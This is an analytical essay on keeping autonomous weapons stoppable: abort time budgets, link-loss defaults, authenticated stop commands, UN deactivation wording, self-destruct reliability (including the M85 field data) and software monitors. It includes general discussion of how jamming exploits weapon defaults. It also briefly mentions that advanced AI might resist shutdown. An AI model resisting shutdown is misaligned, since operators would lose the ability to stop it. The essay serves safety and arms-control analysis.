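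Taking back control can also be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a pilot who suddenly takes over from the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing may crash it. A supervisor who takes over a munition halfway through its dive faces a similar problem, and may steer it away from a bus and into a house. Designers could reduce this risk by programming a standard escape manoeuvre, such as a climb to a set height, that the operator can start with one command.

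### A time budget

Whether an operator has enough time to stop a weapon can be calculated. In a hypothetical case, a munition flying at 50 metres a second commits to a target 1 kilometre away, so it will strike in 20 seconds. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice that the target is wrong and 5 seconds to decide to abort, and the command takes 2 seconds to transmit. It arrives after 15 seconds, when the munition is 250 metres from the target. If the munition needs another 2 seconds to pull out of its dive, the margin is 3 seconds.

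That margin is thin because the time people take varies. If 15 seconds is the average and the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about one command in nine would arrive after the strike, even without counting the time to pull out.

The F-15E crew who spared the church in Serbia had only 12 seconds, too few for an operator who needed 15.

Suppose the same person watches four munitions, looking at each screen for 4 seconds in turn. If a munition commits to a target just after the operator has looked away, 12 seconds pass before the operator looks at that screen again, and the command arrives after 27 seconds. If munitions commit at random moments, and the operator stays with a screen once something happens on it, the abort arrives in time in about 56 per cent of cases.

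An alarm that draws the operator to the right screen removes this wait, but it doesn't help much if two munitions commit at once. The operator spends 13 seconds on the first before turning to the second, and the command to stop the second arrives 28 seconds after it committed. The operator can save both targets only if the second munition commits at least 8 seconds after the first.

A slow link delays the picture on its way to the operator and then the command on its way back. The 15-second budget allows no time for the picture to arrive. If a relay adds a 4-second delay in each direction, the operator sees the munition commit 4 seconds after it happens, takes 13 seconds to notice and decide, and waits another 4 seconds for the command to arrive.

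| Situation | Seconds until the command arrives | Compared with the 20 available |
|---|---|---|
| One munition | 15 | 5 to spare |
| Four munitions, screens in rotation, worst case | 27 | 7 too late |
| Two attacks at once, second abort | 28 | 8 too late |
| One munition, 4-second delay each way | 21 | 1 too late |
| Four attacks at once, one command suspends all | 15 | 5 to spare |

The last row applies if the operator suspends all attacks after seeing a single mistake. This would also stop correct attacks, which is usually acceptable if the targets are parked vehicles but a serious drawback if they are incoming missiles.

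If a munition flies at *v* metres a second and the whole process takes *t* seconds, the munition has to commit at least *vt* metres from its target. At 50 metres a second, a 15-second process needs 750 metres and a 27-second process needs 1,350.

Designers can give the operator more time to step in by having the munition report its selected target earlier. The ICRC suggests a similar safeguard that always alerts the operator and leaves enough time to intervene or authorise before the weapon starts an attack. But an earlier alert is sent from farther away, when the camera image shows less detail. An operator who gets 40 seconds' notice of an attack on a blurred shape may spend the first 25 waiting for a better picture.

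It may be simpler to have the munition circle until a person approves the attack than to rely on a person to stop it. A slow link or a busy operator would then delay the attack instead of allowing a mistaken one. The munition would no longer be autonomous in that mode, and the approach doesn't work if the link fails altogether.

### What a weapon does when its link fails

Designers have to decide what a weapon will do if it can no longer receive commands. It can continue its mission, hold fire, return, land or end its flight. The consequences of each option differ a good deal between a missile defence battery at a base, a loitering munition and a crewless vessel.

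| After the link fails | Missile defence battery | Loitering munition | Crewless vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Protects the base, but may shoot down a friendly aircraft | May attack civilians with nobody able to intervene | May fire on a fishing boat or a neutral ship |
| Hold fire | Leaves the base exposed | Prevents attacks, but only postpones the landing | Can wait for a long time, but the enemy may capture it |
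| Return | Impossible for a fixed battery | Brings a live warhead back to its own troops | Works well if it can avoid other ships |
| Land or stop | Amounts to holding fire | Leaves a live warhead where people may find it | May drift into a shipping lane |
| End its flight | Possible only for an interceptor already in the air | Crashes or explodes, so the place matters | Means sinking it, which loses the vessel and may pollute |

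The battery is the easiest to deal with, because its crew may be close enough to use a cable or a switch. The crew may therefore still control the launchers after losing contact with headquarters. If they can still approve each shot, the battery can switch to a mode that requires their approval. If they can't, the right default depends on what else is in the sky.

Holding fire seems the best first response to a lost link for the loitering munition in most places. It does little harm if the link comes back after a minute. If the link doesn't come back, the munition has to go somewhere before its fuel runs out. Returning requires reliable navigation, which the enemy may also be jamming, and the route home could show the enemy where the launch crew is. The commander could instead choose an empty field in advance for the munition to crash in, but would need to choose it as carefully as the search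 area.

A vessel has more time than either. It can hold fire and sail slowly towards a meeting point, although it needs to avoid collisions on the way. Because the vessel could stay out of contact for days, continuing to search for targets would be hard to justify except in waters that only the enemy uses.

These defaults also have to work when several things fail together. A munition instructed to return to its launch point may be unable to do so if it has also lost its position. For cases where nobody can intervene safely, the ICRC recommends built-in fail-safes, including deactivation after a malfunction or in an unknown environment. But it points out that an immediate stop can do harm, as when a self-driving car halts on a busy motorway.

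Designers must also specify how long the radio link can be lost before the weapon treats it as failed. Links often drop out for a second or two, and a munition that returned to base each time would be useless. One solution is a permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it. Suppose the permission lasts 10 minutes and 20 civilian vehicles an hour use the road. A munition that lost its link just after a renewal would encounter about three of them before it had to hold fire. If its recogniser wrongly identifies 2 per cent of such vehicles as targets, the chance of at least one error is about 6 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the permission lasted an hour.

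An enemy can exploit whatever the weapon is designed to do when it loses contact with its operator. If it stops, jamming is a complete defence against it. A weapon that continues will keep attacking without human supervision while it is jammed. Giving the weapon a permission to attack that expires after ten minutes without contact only limits both problems, because the enemy can still stop the weapon by jamming it for ten minutes, and nobody can supervise it during that time.

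Armies that face constant jamming have a strong reason to choose "continue" when the link fails. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones. One response has been to connect the drone to its operator by a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable can snag or break and limits the drone's range. Another has been software that follows a target after the link fails. If an operator picked the target beforehand, American policy could still class such a drone as semi-autonomous, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. A drone that went on to look for a new target by itself would be autonomous, and nobody could reach it to stop it.

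This pressure may be weakening a safeguard that was once normal. In 2019 the ICRC reported that people supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and could divert or deactivate them. Most of those weapons defended ships or bases, where a crew is usually nearby.

### What the American rule requires after link loss

Under the American directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended must end it or get further input from the operator. If the link to the operator has failed, the weapon can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

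But a failed link doesn't trigger the rule by itself. A munition may be unable to receive commands and still be inside its search area, within its time limit and on course for something that matches its target profile. Whether it may continue depends on what the commander intended. It has to stop if the commander meant it to attack only while somebody was watching, but it can carry on if the commander accepted that nobody would be able to reach it. The instructions for each mission should therefore specify whether permission to attack ends when the link does. Otherwise the designers will in effect have made that decision years earlier, without knowing where the weapon would be used.

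The rule also covers only the engagement. A munition that breaks off its dive and resumes its search has ended one engagement and may soon begin another. Other safety requirements and the mission planners determine what it should do with its remaining fuel.

Before the experts in Geneva adopted their report, Türkiye said it understood the paragraph on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised, according to the United Nations transcript. It also said that references to control did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This is sensible for navigation, since a munition that has lost its link can't return home without steering itself. Self-protection is more troubling, because a crewless vessel that fires on an approaching patrol boat to protect itself has made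 an autonomous attack. The people aboard the boat may only have wanted to find out why the vessel was drifting.

### A stop command that an enemy can't use

An enemy can jam the radio channel that lets an operator stop a weapon, or try to forge commands on it. A forged stop command could switch off a missile defence battery minutes before a raid, and a forged resume command could reactivate a weapon that the operator had suspended.

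Authentication makes it very difficult to forge a command. The console and the weapon share a secret key. The console uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and a running number, and the weapon carries out the command only if the code is correct and the number is new. An enemy without the key can't calculate the code, and replaying a recording of an earlier command fails because its number has already been used.

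Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and if a crew loads the wrong key, the weapon will reject a genuine order to stop. The risk is realistic, since the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had not loaded the codes for one of the systems that identified friendly aircraft. A neighbouring allied unit may be the first to see that a munition is heading for the unit's vehicles, but it can't stop the munition without a key that the owner may be reluctant to share.

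One way to ease the conflict is to make the weapon easier to stop than to start. Several units could hold a key that only suspends attacks, while only the weapon's own commander holds the key to resume them. An enemy who captured the first key could then stop the weapon but not restart it. This works well for a loitering munition, because a forged stop command wastes one munition, while rejecting a genuine one may kill a busload of people. It could be disastrous for the missile defence battery, because whoever held the key could leave the whole base undefended.

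A US Department of Defense directive requires designers to match protection against tampering and hacking to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. The munition and the battery can therefore have different levels of protection, since the consequences differ. But the directive gives no guidance for cases where reducing one danger increases the other, such as when stronger protection on the stop command makes a genuine stop more likely to fail.

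The stop mechanism should also be independent of the system it is meant to stop. The department's definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end engagements even "in the event of a weapon system failure". A command that passes through the main computer is useless if that computer has frozen. A separate receiver that cuts power to the fuze would still work, although it adds weight and gives the enemy another component to attack. Some researchers worry that advanced AI might resist being shut down, but this could apply only to a system that can plan ahead and interfere with its own controls, not to a weapon that follows fixed rules or a recogniser that labels images.

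Crews and testers should try the stop command often, including under jamming and when the operator is busy. Thirty successful stops on a quiet range are weak evidence that the command will work on a battlefield full of radio noise.

### The deactivation clause in the UN talks

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS recommends that states ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapons have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, which automatically make them harmless. This recommendation appears in a list of measures for ensuring human judgement and control.

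The "and/or" in the provision allows a state to provide human deactivation, an automatic mechanism or both. A munition that nobody can contact for ten hours would therefore comply if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran low. This would prevent it from being left on the ground as an unexploded bomb, but would not protect the passengers of a coach it attacked in the second hour. The automatic option is an odd inclusion in a list about human control, because the person's part in it ends before launch.

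The provision is flexible for practical reasons. Radio barely reaches a torpedo in deep water, and a gun on a warship doesn't need to destroy itself if the crew can cut its power. A stricter provision could still have accommodated both by requiring human deactivation wherever it was feasible and an automatic mechanism for any weapon that might go out of reach. States that own munitions designed to work without a communications link would probably have blocked it.

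"Timely" is also undefined. The most useful reading is that a stop must be able to take effect before the next attack. Whether it can depends on how many weapons each operator supervises and how fast the link is. In the time budget, an operator using the same button would meet this standard when supervising one munition but often fail it when supervising four.

It is less clear whether the provision survived the final cuts. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft's specific measures on human judgement and control, and their level of detail. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the points it wanted the group to retain. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair did not mention deactivation when he went through his main changes to these paragraphs on 3 September. Human Rights Watch also did not include it in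 the list of deletions it reported after the session.

The adopted report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, therefore probably keeps some form of the provision. But this is inferred from what people did not say, and Austria complained of last-minute deletions. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when he presented the report a week later that it specified how people exercise control and judgement and set out relevant measures, but he didn't name deactivation among them. There is even less evidence on whether the "and/or" remains. If it does, the experts who meet in 2027 and 2028 could make a considerable difference by changing it to "and" for weapons that can lose contact with their operators.

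## Self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation

An automatic mechanism may make a weapon harmless even when no operator can reach it. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS names self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation but doesn't define them. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, does define them. It is an older agreement under the same convention and restricts landmines and booby-traps. Most of the evidence on how well such mechanisms work comes from mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosive charges over an area.

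### What each mechanism leaves behind

Under the protocol, a self-destruction mechanism works automatically and "secures the destruction of the munition". It may be part of the munition or attached to its outside. If it works, only fragments remain, so nobody has to clear an unexploded munition. But the munition explodes without anyone checking who is nearby.

A self-neutralisation mechanism is always built into the munition and makes it inoperable without destroying it, so the whole weapon stays on the ground with its explosive inside. The definition doesn't require the change to be permanent, and somebody might be able to repair the weapon.

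Self-deactivation makes a munition inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component" that it needs, such as a battery. It is a good back-up because a battery runs down without any mechanism having to act at the right moment. But the whole weapon is left behind, and anyone who finds it can't see whether the battery is flat. The protocol bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device (which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it) if the device can keep working after the mine has stopped.

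Clearance teams have to treat a neutralised or deactivated weapon as live until they have examined it. Self-neutralisation and self-deactivation may therefore save lives without greatly reducing clearance work.

### What could trigger them

A mine usually needs only a clock. Designers of an autonomous weapon could use several triggers, each with its own weakness:

| Trigger | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
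|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A weapon that stays live after its mission | Does nothing before the time is up |
| Leaving an area | Attacks outside the area the commander approved | Relies on navigation, which an enemy can jam or falsify |
| Lost link | A weapon that nobody can stop | An enemy can set it off by jamming |
| Low battery | A weapon that comes down live when its power runs out | Fails if the mechanism itself needs power that has gone |
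| Detected fault | A weapon that has begun to malfunction | Misses some faults and reacts to others that aren't there |

Elapsed time and a low battery usually mean that the mission is over, so little is lost if the response is irreversible. The other three conditions may be temporary or mistaken. A link can come back after a few seconds, and a munition that seems to have crossed its boundary may have calculated its position wrongly. In these cases it seems better to hold fire first and destroy or disable the weapon only if the problem lasts. A timer is still useful as a last resort because it depends on little else.

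### Drifting mines and spent torpedoes

States agreed to rules of this kind as early as 1907, in Hague Convention VIII. It forbids laying unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

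These rules closely match the triggers in the table. The first combines lost control with a time limit, the second resembles leaving an area, and the third applies when the mission ends.

The convention had large gaps. States that didn't yet own suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every state in the war had joined. According to a legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since, although it has influenced customary law. It also doesn't strictly cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. States drafting rules for autonomous weapons could leave a similar gap if they tied a safeguard to one kind of sensor or radio link.

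### One mine in a thousand

The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II sets numerical standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver from a distance. Manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature so that, with both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standards unless they are in a marked, fenced and monitored area.

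Other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, need an effective mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and no numerical standards apply to them. States could also delay meeting the standards for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years.

The protocol has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the protocol regulates mines but doesn't ban them. The parties couldn't agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to the Ottawa Convention, a separate treaty that bans them.

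The figure of one in 1,000 comes from multiplying two probabilities. If 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct and the back-up fails in 1 per cent of those, the share that stays live is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 would have failed to self-destruct after 30 days, and 10 would still be live after 120 days.

The second probability has to be the back-up's failure rate *among mines that have failed to self-destruct*. Testers who measure a 1 per cent failure rate on ordinary mines can use it here only if the two failures are independent. Suppose instead that one mine in 100 has a defect, such as corrosion, that disables both mechanisms. Self-destruction still fails in 10 per cent of mines, and the back-up works in 99 per cent of the failures not caused by the shared defect. The share that stays live is then 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01, or about 1.1 per cent. The army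 would leave 109 live mines instead of 10, although most of its test results would look the same.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The best field evidence concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams. An artillery shell releases 49 of them in the air, and each should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off a few seconds later. Manufacturers and armies claimed that under 1 per cent would fail, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent.

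King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, studied places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. Their teams searched the surface and the soil for duds (bomblets that had failed to explode). To find out how many bomblets had fallen, they located the empty shells and other shell parts and multiplied the number of shells by 49. Three sites gave firm results, with the percentages rounded down:

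| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The count was cautious. The first site probably had only three shells, which would raise its dud rate to about 13 per cent. At Bafliyah, the team left out 43 duds from three shells that had opened too low or not at all. Including them would have doubled the rate there to 25 per cent.

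Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has also made an older M85 without a self-destruct device. Duds of that type could have distorted the results, but King and colleagues photographed the bomblets and distinguished the two types.

The way the sites were selected is a more serious problem. Clearance organisations reported places where they had found duds, so a strike that left none would not have been on the list. This probably makes 10 per cent too high as an average for all M85s fired into Lebanon, but it can't reconcile the findings with the claimed rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, if bomblets failed independently, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 times.

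Conditions in Lebanon were also fairly good for the M85. The ground was mostly hard, the bomblets were well maintained, and the gun crews were under little pressure. The M85 failed less often than the older American bomblets used in the same war, but King and colleagues don't know how much of the difference came from the self-destruct mechanism and how much from age, storage or better manufacturing.

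### Why the tests looked so much better

Norway tested 9,408 M85 bomblets in 2006 and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.1 per cent. The test range had flat, hard gravel, which suits impact fuzes, so the self-destruct mechanism set off only 26 bomblets. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.4 per cent.

The back-up self-destruct mechanism destroyed 26 of the 130 bomblets that failed to explode on impact, or one in five, leaving 104 duds. Of these duds, 95 had never armed, and the mechanism could not work until the bomblet had armed. Among the 35 bomblets that armed but failed to explode on impact, the mechanism worked in 26, or 74 per cent, but this figure is uncertain because the sample is so small.

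The two mechanisms also shared a detonator, so a defective detonator disabled both. Their failures were therefore not independent, which is the problem noted with the calculation for mines. A designer who multiplied the separate failure rates would have expected far fewer duds than the tests produced.

Some manufacturers preferred to count only armed duds, and one claim for the M85 put this "hazardous dud rate" at 0.06 per cent. About half of the duds in Lebanon were armed, which makes the comparable rate there about 5 per cent. Unarmed duds can also explode. When Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85s in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport, 18 exploded, although the researchers had expected none to.

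The Technical Annex has a similar weakness because it counts only mines that still "function as a mine". A mine that no longer reacts to a footstep but explodes in a scrap dealer's lorry could meet the standard. In April 2007 an M85 killed a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata when she disturbed it while gardening.

### The cluster-munition treaty's answer

During the negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, some states wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below 1 per cent. The treaty that states adopted in 2008 is much stricter. In general it covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, according to the United Nations text. A munition with explosive submunitions of this size can escape the ban on technical grounds only if it meets all of these conditions:

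- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 is far from meeting the first two conditions. Under this treaty, self-destruction is an extra precaution for weapons that are already few and aimed at single objects. The third condition is also relevant to autonomous weapons, since a submunition that detects and attacks a vehicle may be selecting a target. The treaty treats this ability as a way to avoid scattering explosives over a wide area, but sets no standard for how well the submunition must distinguish a tank from a tractor.

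The dispute has returned, with Lithuania leaving the convention and arguing that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms reduce the humanitarian problem. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects this, saying that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the conclusions about the M85. The organisation campaigns against these weapons and helped produce the original study, so its judgement isn't independent. But a manufacturer that disagrees could publish field results, and test results alone would no longer be convincing.

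### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Loitering munitions differ most from cluster munitions in number. Norwegian People's Aid compares 500 single-warhead missiles with 500 that each carry 950 submunitions. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the first group leaves 50 duds and the second 47,500. The hypothetical army with 50 loitering munitions would leave about five if none found a target and self-destruction failed in a tenth of them. Five large objects are much easier for a clearance team to deal with than a field of bomblets.

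Larger weapons also have room for better mechanisms. The M85 had to fit into a stack inside a shell and withstand a violent launch, and these stresses damaged many of its fuzes. A munition that flies like a small aircraft avoids some of them and can test its circuits before take-off.

The gap between test and combat results also applies to autonomous weapons, as does the risk that one fault disables several safeguards. A munition could have a clock, a boundary check and a fault detector that all run on one computer, and all three would fail if the computer froze. Testers should therefore break the main system on purpose and count how often the back-up still works. Thousands of flights without a fault would reveal little about the back-up, just as Norway's tests on hard gravel revealed little about the M85's self-destruct mechanism.

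A mine endangers one spot, which its owner can record, but a munition in flight may be anywhere within its range when the mechanism acts. If it is jammed, nobody may know where it came down. A bomblet's self-destruct mechanism deals with a weapon that has already failed to explode, whereas an autonomous weapon is most dangerous while it is working and choosing targets, before most of these mechanisms act.

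### Objections to automatic mechanisms

**Self-destruction may kill people.** Suppose an exploding munition kills everyone outdoors within 20 metres. In a village with 500 people outdoors per square kilometre, one explosion would kill 0.6 people on average. Over fields with five people outdoors per square kilometre, it would kill 0.006. Self-destruction may therefore be the right choice over fields or open sea, but over a town a neutralised munition would usually do less harm, even though a team has to collect it. If the weapon offers both options, the commander can choose between them before launch.

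One fair objection, particularly to fault detectors, is that an early trigger loses the mission. Over 1,000 flights of ten hours each, an army whose detector wrongly disabled a healthy munition in 1 per cent of flight hours would lose about 96 munitions. If 1 per cent of flights would otherwise end in an unintended engagement, and the detector prevented four in ten of these, it would stop four wrong attacks. Some commanders would switch such a detector off. If the munition instead held fire and repeated the check, and nine in ten false alarms cleared, the army would lose only about 10 munitions.

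An enemy who recovers a disabled weapon could reuse its explosive or study its target-recognition software for flaws, and civilians may take the weapon apart for scrap. Self-destruction largely prevents this, so armies may prefer it even where neutralisation would be safer for bystanders. Erasing the weapon's software and encryption keys reduces what an enemy can learn but leaves the explosive in place. A record of where weapons came down helps the army, and also helps clearance teams if the army shares it.

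The objection that the mechanism doesn't prevent a wrong attack is correct. The hypothetical munition that circles for ten hours would still have its 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target before it destroyed itself. Setting it to self-destruct sooner would reduce the risk only by shortening the search, as any limit on duration would. Self-destruction might even increase the risk if it makes commanders less careful. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the M85's promised reliability "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care.

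A self-destruct mechanism that fails can also make clearance harder. A dud M85 bomblet has two ways to explode instead of one, and disposal teams can't make an armed one safe by hand, as they can with some simpler bomblets. Such a mechanism has to work often enough to make up for the danger it adds when it fails.

### Software monitors

Destroying or disabling the whole weapon is a drastic response to a fault in one function. A milder response is to use a software monitor, a separate, simple program that checks what a complicated program is about to do. If the planned action breaks a rule, the monitor transfers control to a basic function that engineers have been able to test much more thoroughly.

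In a loitering munition, a learned program might choose the route and the target. Several times a second, a monitor would check that the route stays inside the permitted area, that the time limit has not passed and that the navigation sensors give consistent readings. If any check failed, the monitor would block attacks and start a simple manoeuvre, such as climbing and circling. F-16 fighters carry a similar system, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and gives control back to the pilot.

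The monitor has to act while the basic function can still succeed. Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres a second, the monitor needs 2 seconds to detect a problem and switch to the basic function, and turning round takes another 300 metres. The monitor must then intervene at least 400 metres from the boundary. If the munition's position may be wrong by 150 metres, the margin grows to 550 metres. In a search area two kilometres wide, margins on both sides would leave only 900 metres. Commanders will be tempted to reduce the margins, and engineers should explain how that would weaken the protection.

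Monitors work best for rules that are easy to state, such as limits on position, time and the number of attacks. No simple rule can distinguish a tank from other vehicles. A munition that misidentifies a coach as a tank can attack it without breaking any of these limits. A monitor could catch the mistake only with a second recogniser, which might make the same error. A monitor also fails along with the main program if both use the same false satellite signal.

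UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) gives a more general warning, based on Perrow's theory of normal accidents, and notes that back-ups didn't prevent the Chernobyl meltdown or the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A monitor is another component that can fail, for instance by taking control from a program that was working correctly. This is a good reason to keep monitors small, but it hardly justifies omitting them, because a program that only compares a position with a boundary is far easier to check than a learned recogniser.

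There is little public evidence on monitors in actual weapons. *Risks and Control Measures*, which Maathuis and Cools presented at a 2025 conference on cyber warfare, reviews proposals for making autonomous weapons safer. One is ContainerDrone, a software framework meant to counter attacks that overload a drone's computer. It switches to a secure mode when it detects a breach of its security rules. This supports the idea that a drone can change to a safer mode by itself, but the paper doesn't report how often the framework misses an attack or switches without cause.

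Buyers would need both figures, measured with faults that the monitor's developers hadn't seen. They would also need to know what happens after the switch, because a munition that circles safely for an hour still has to come down. If the fault remains, the munition will then depend on one of the three older mechanisms.
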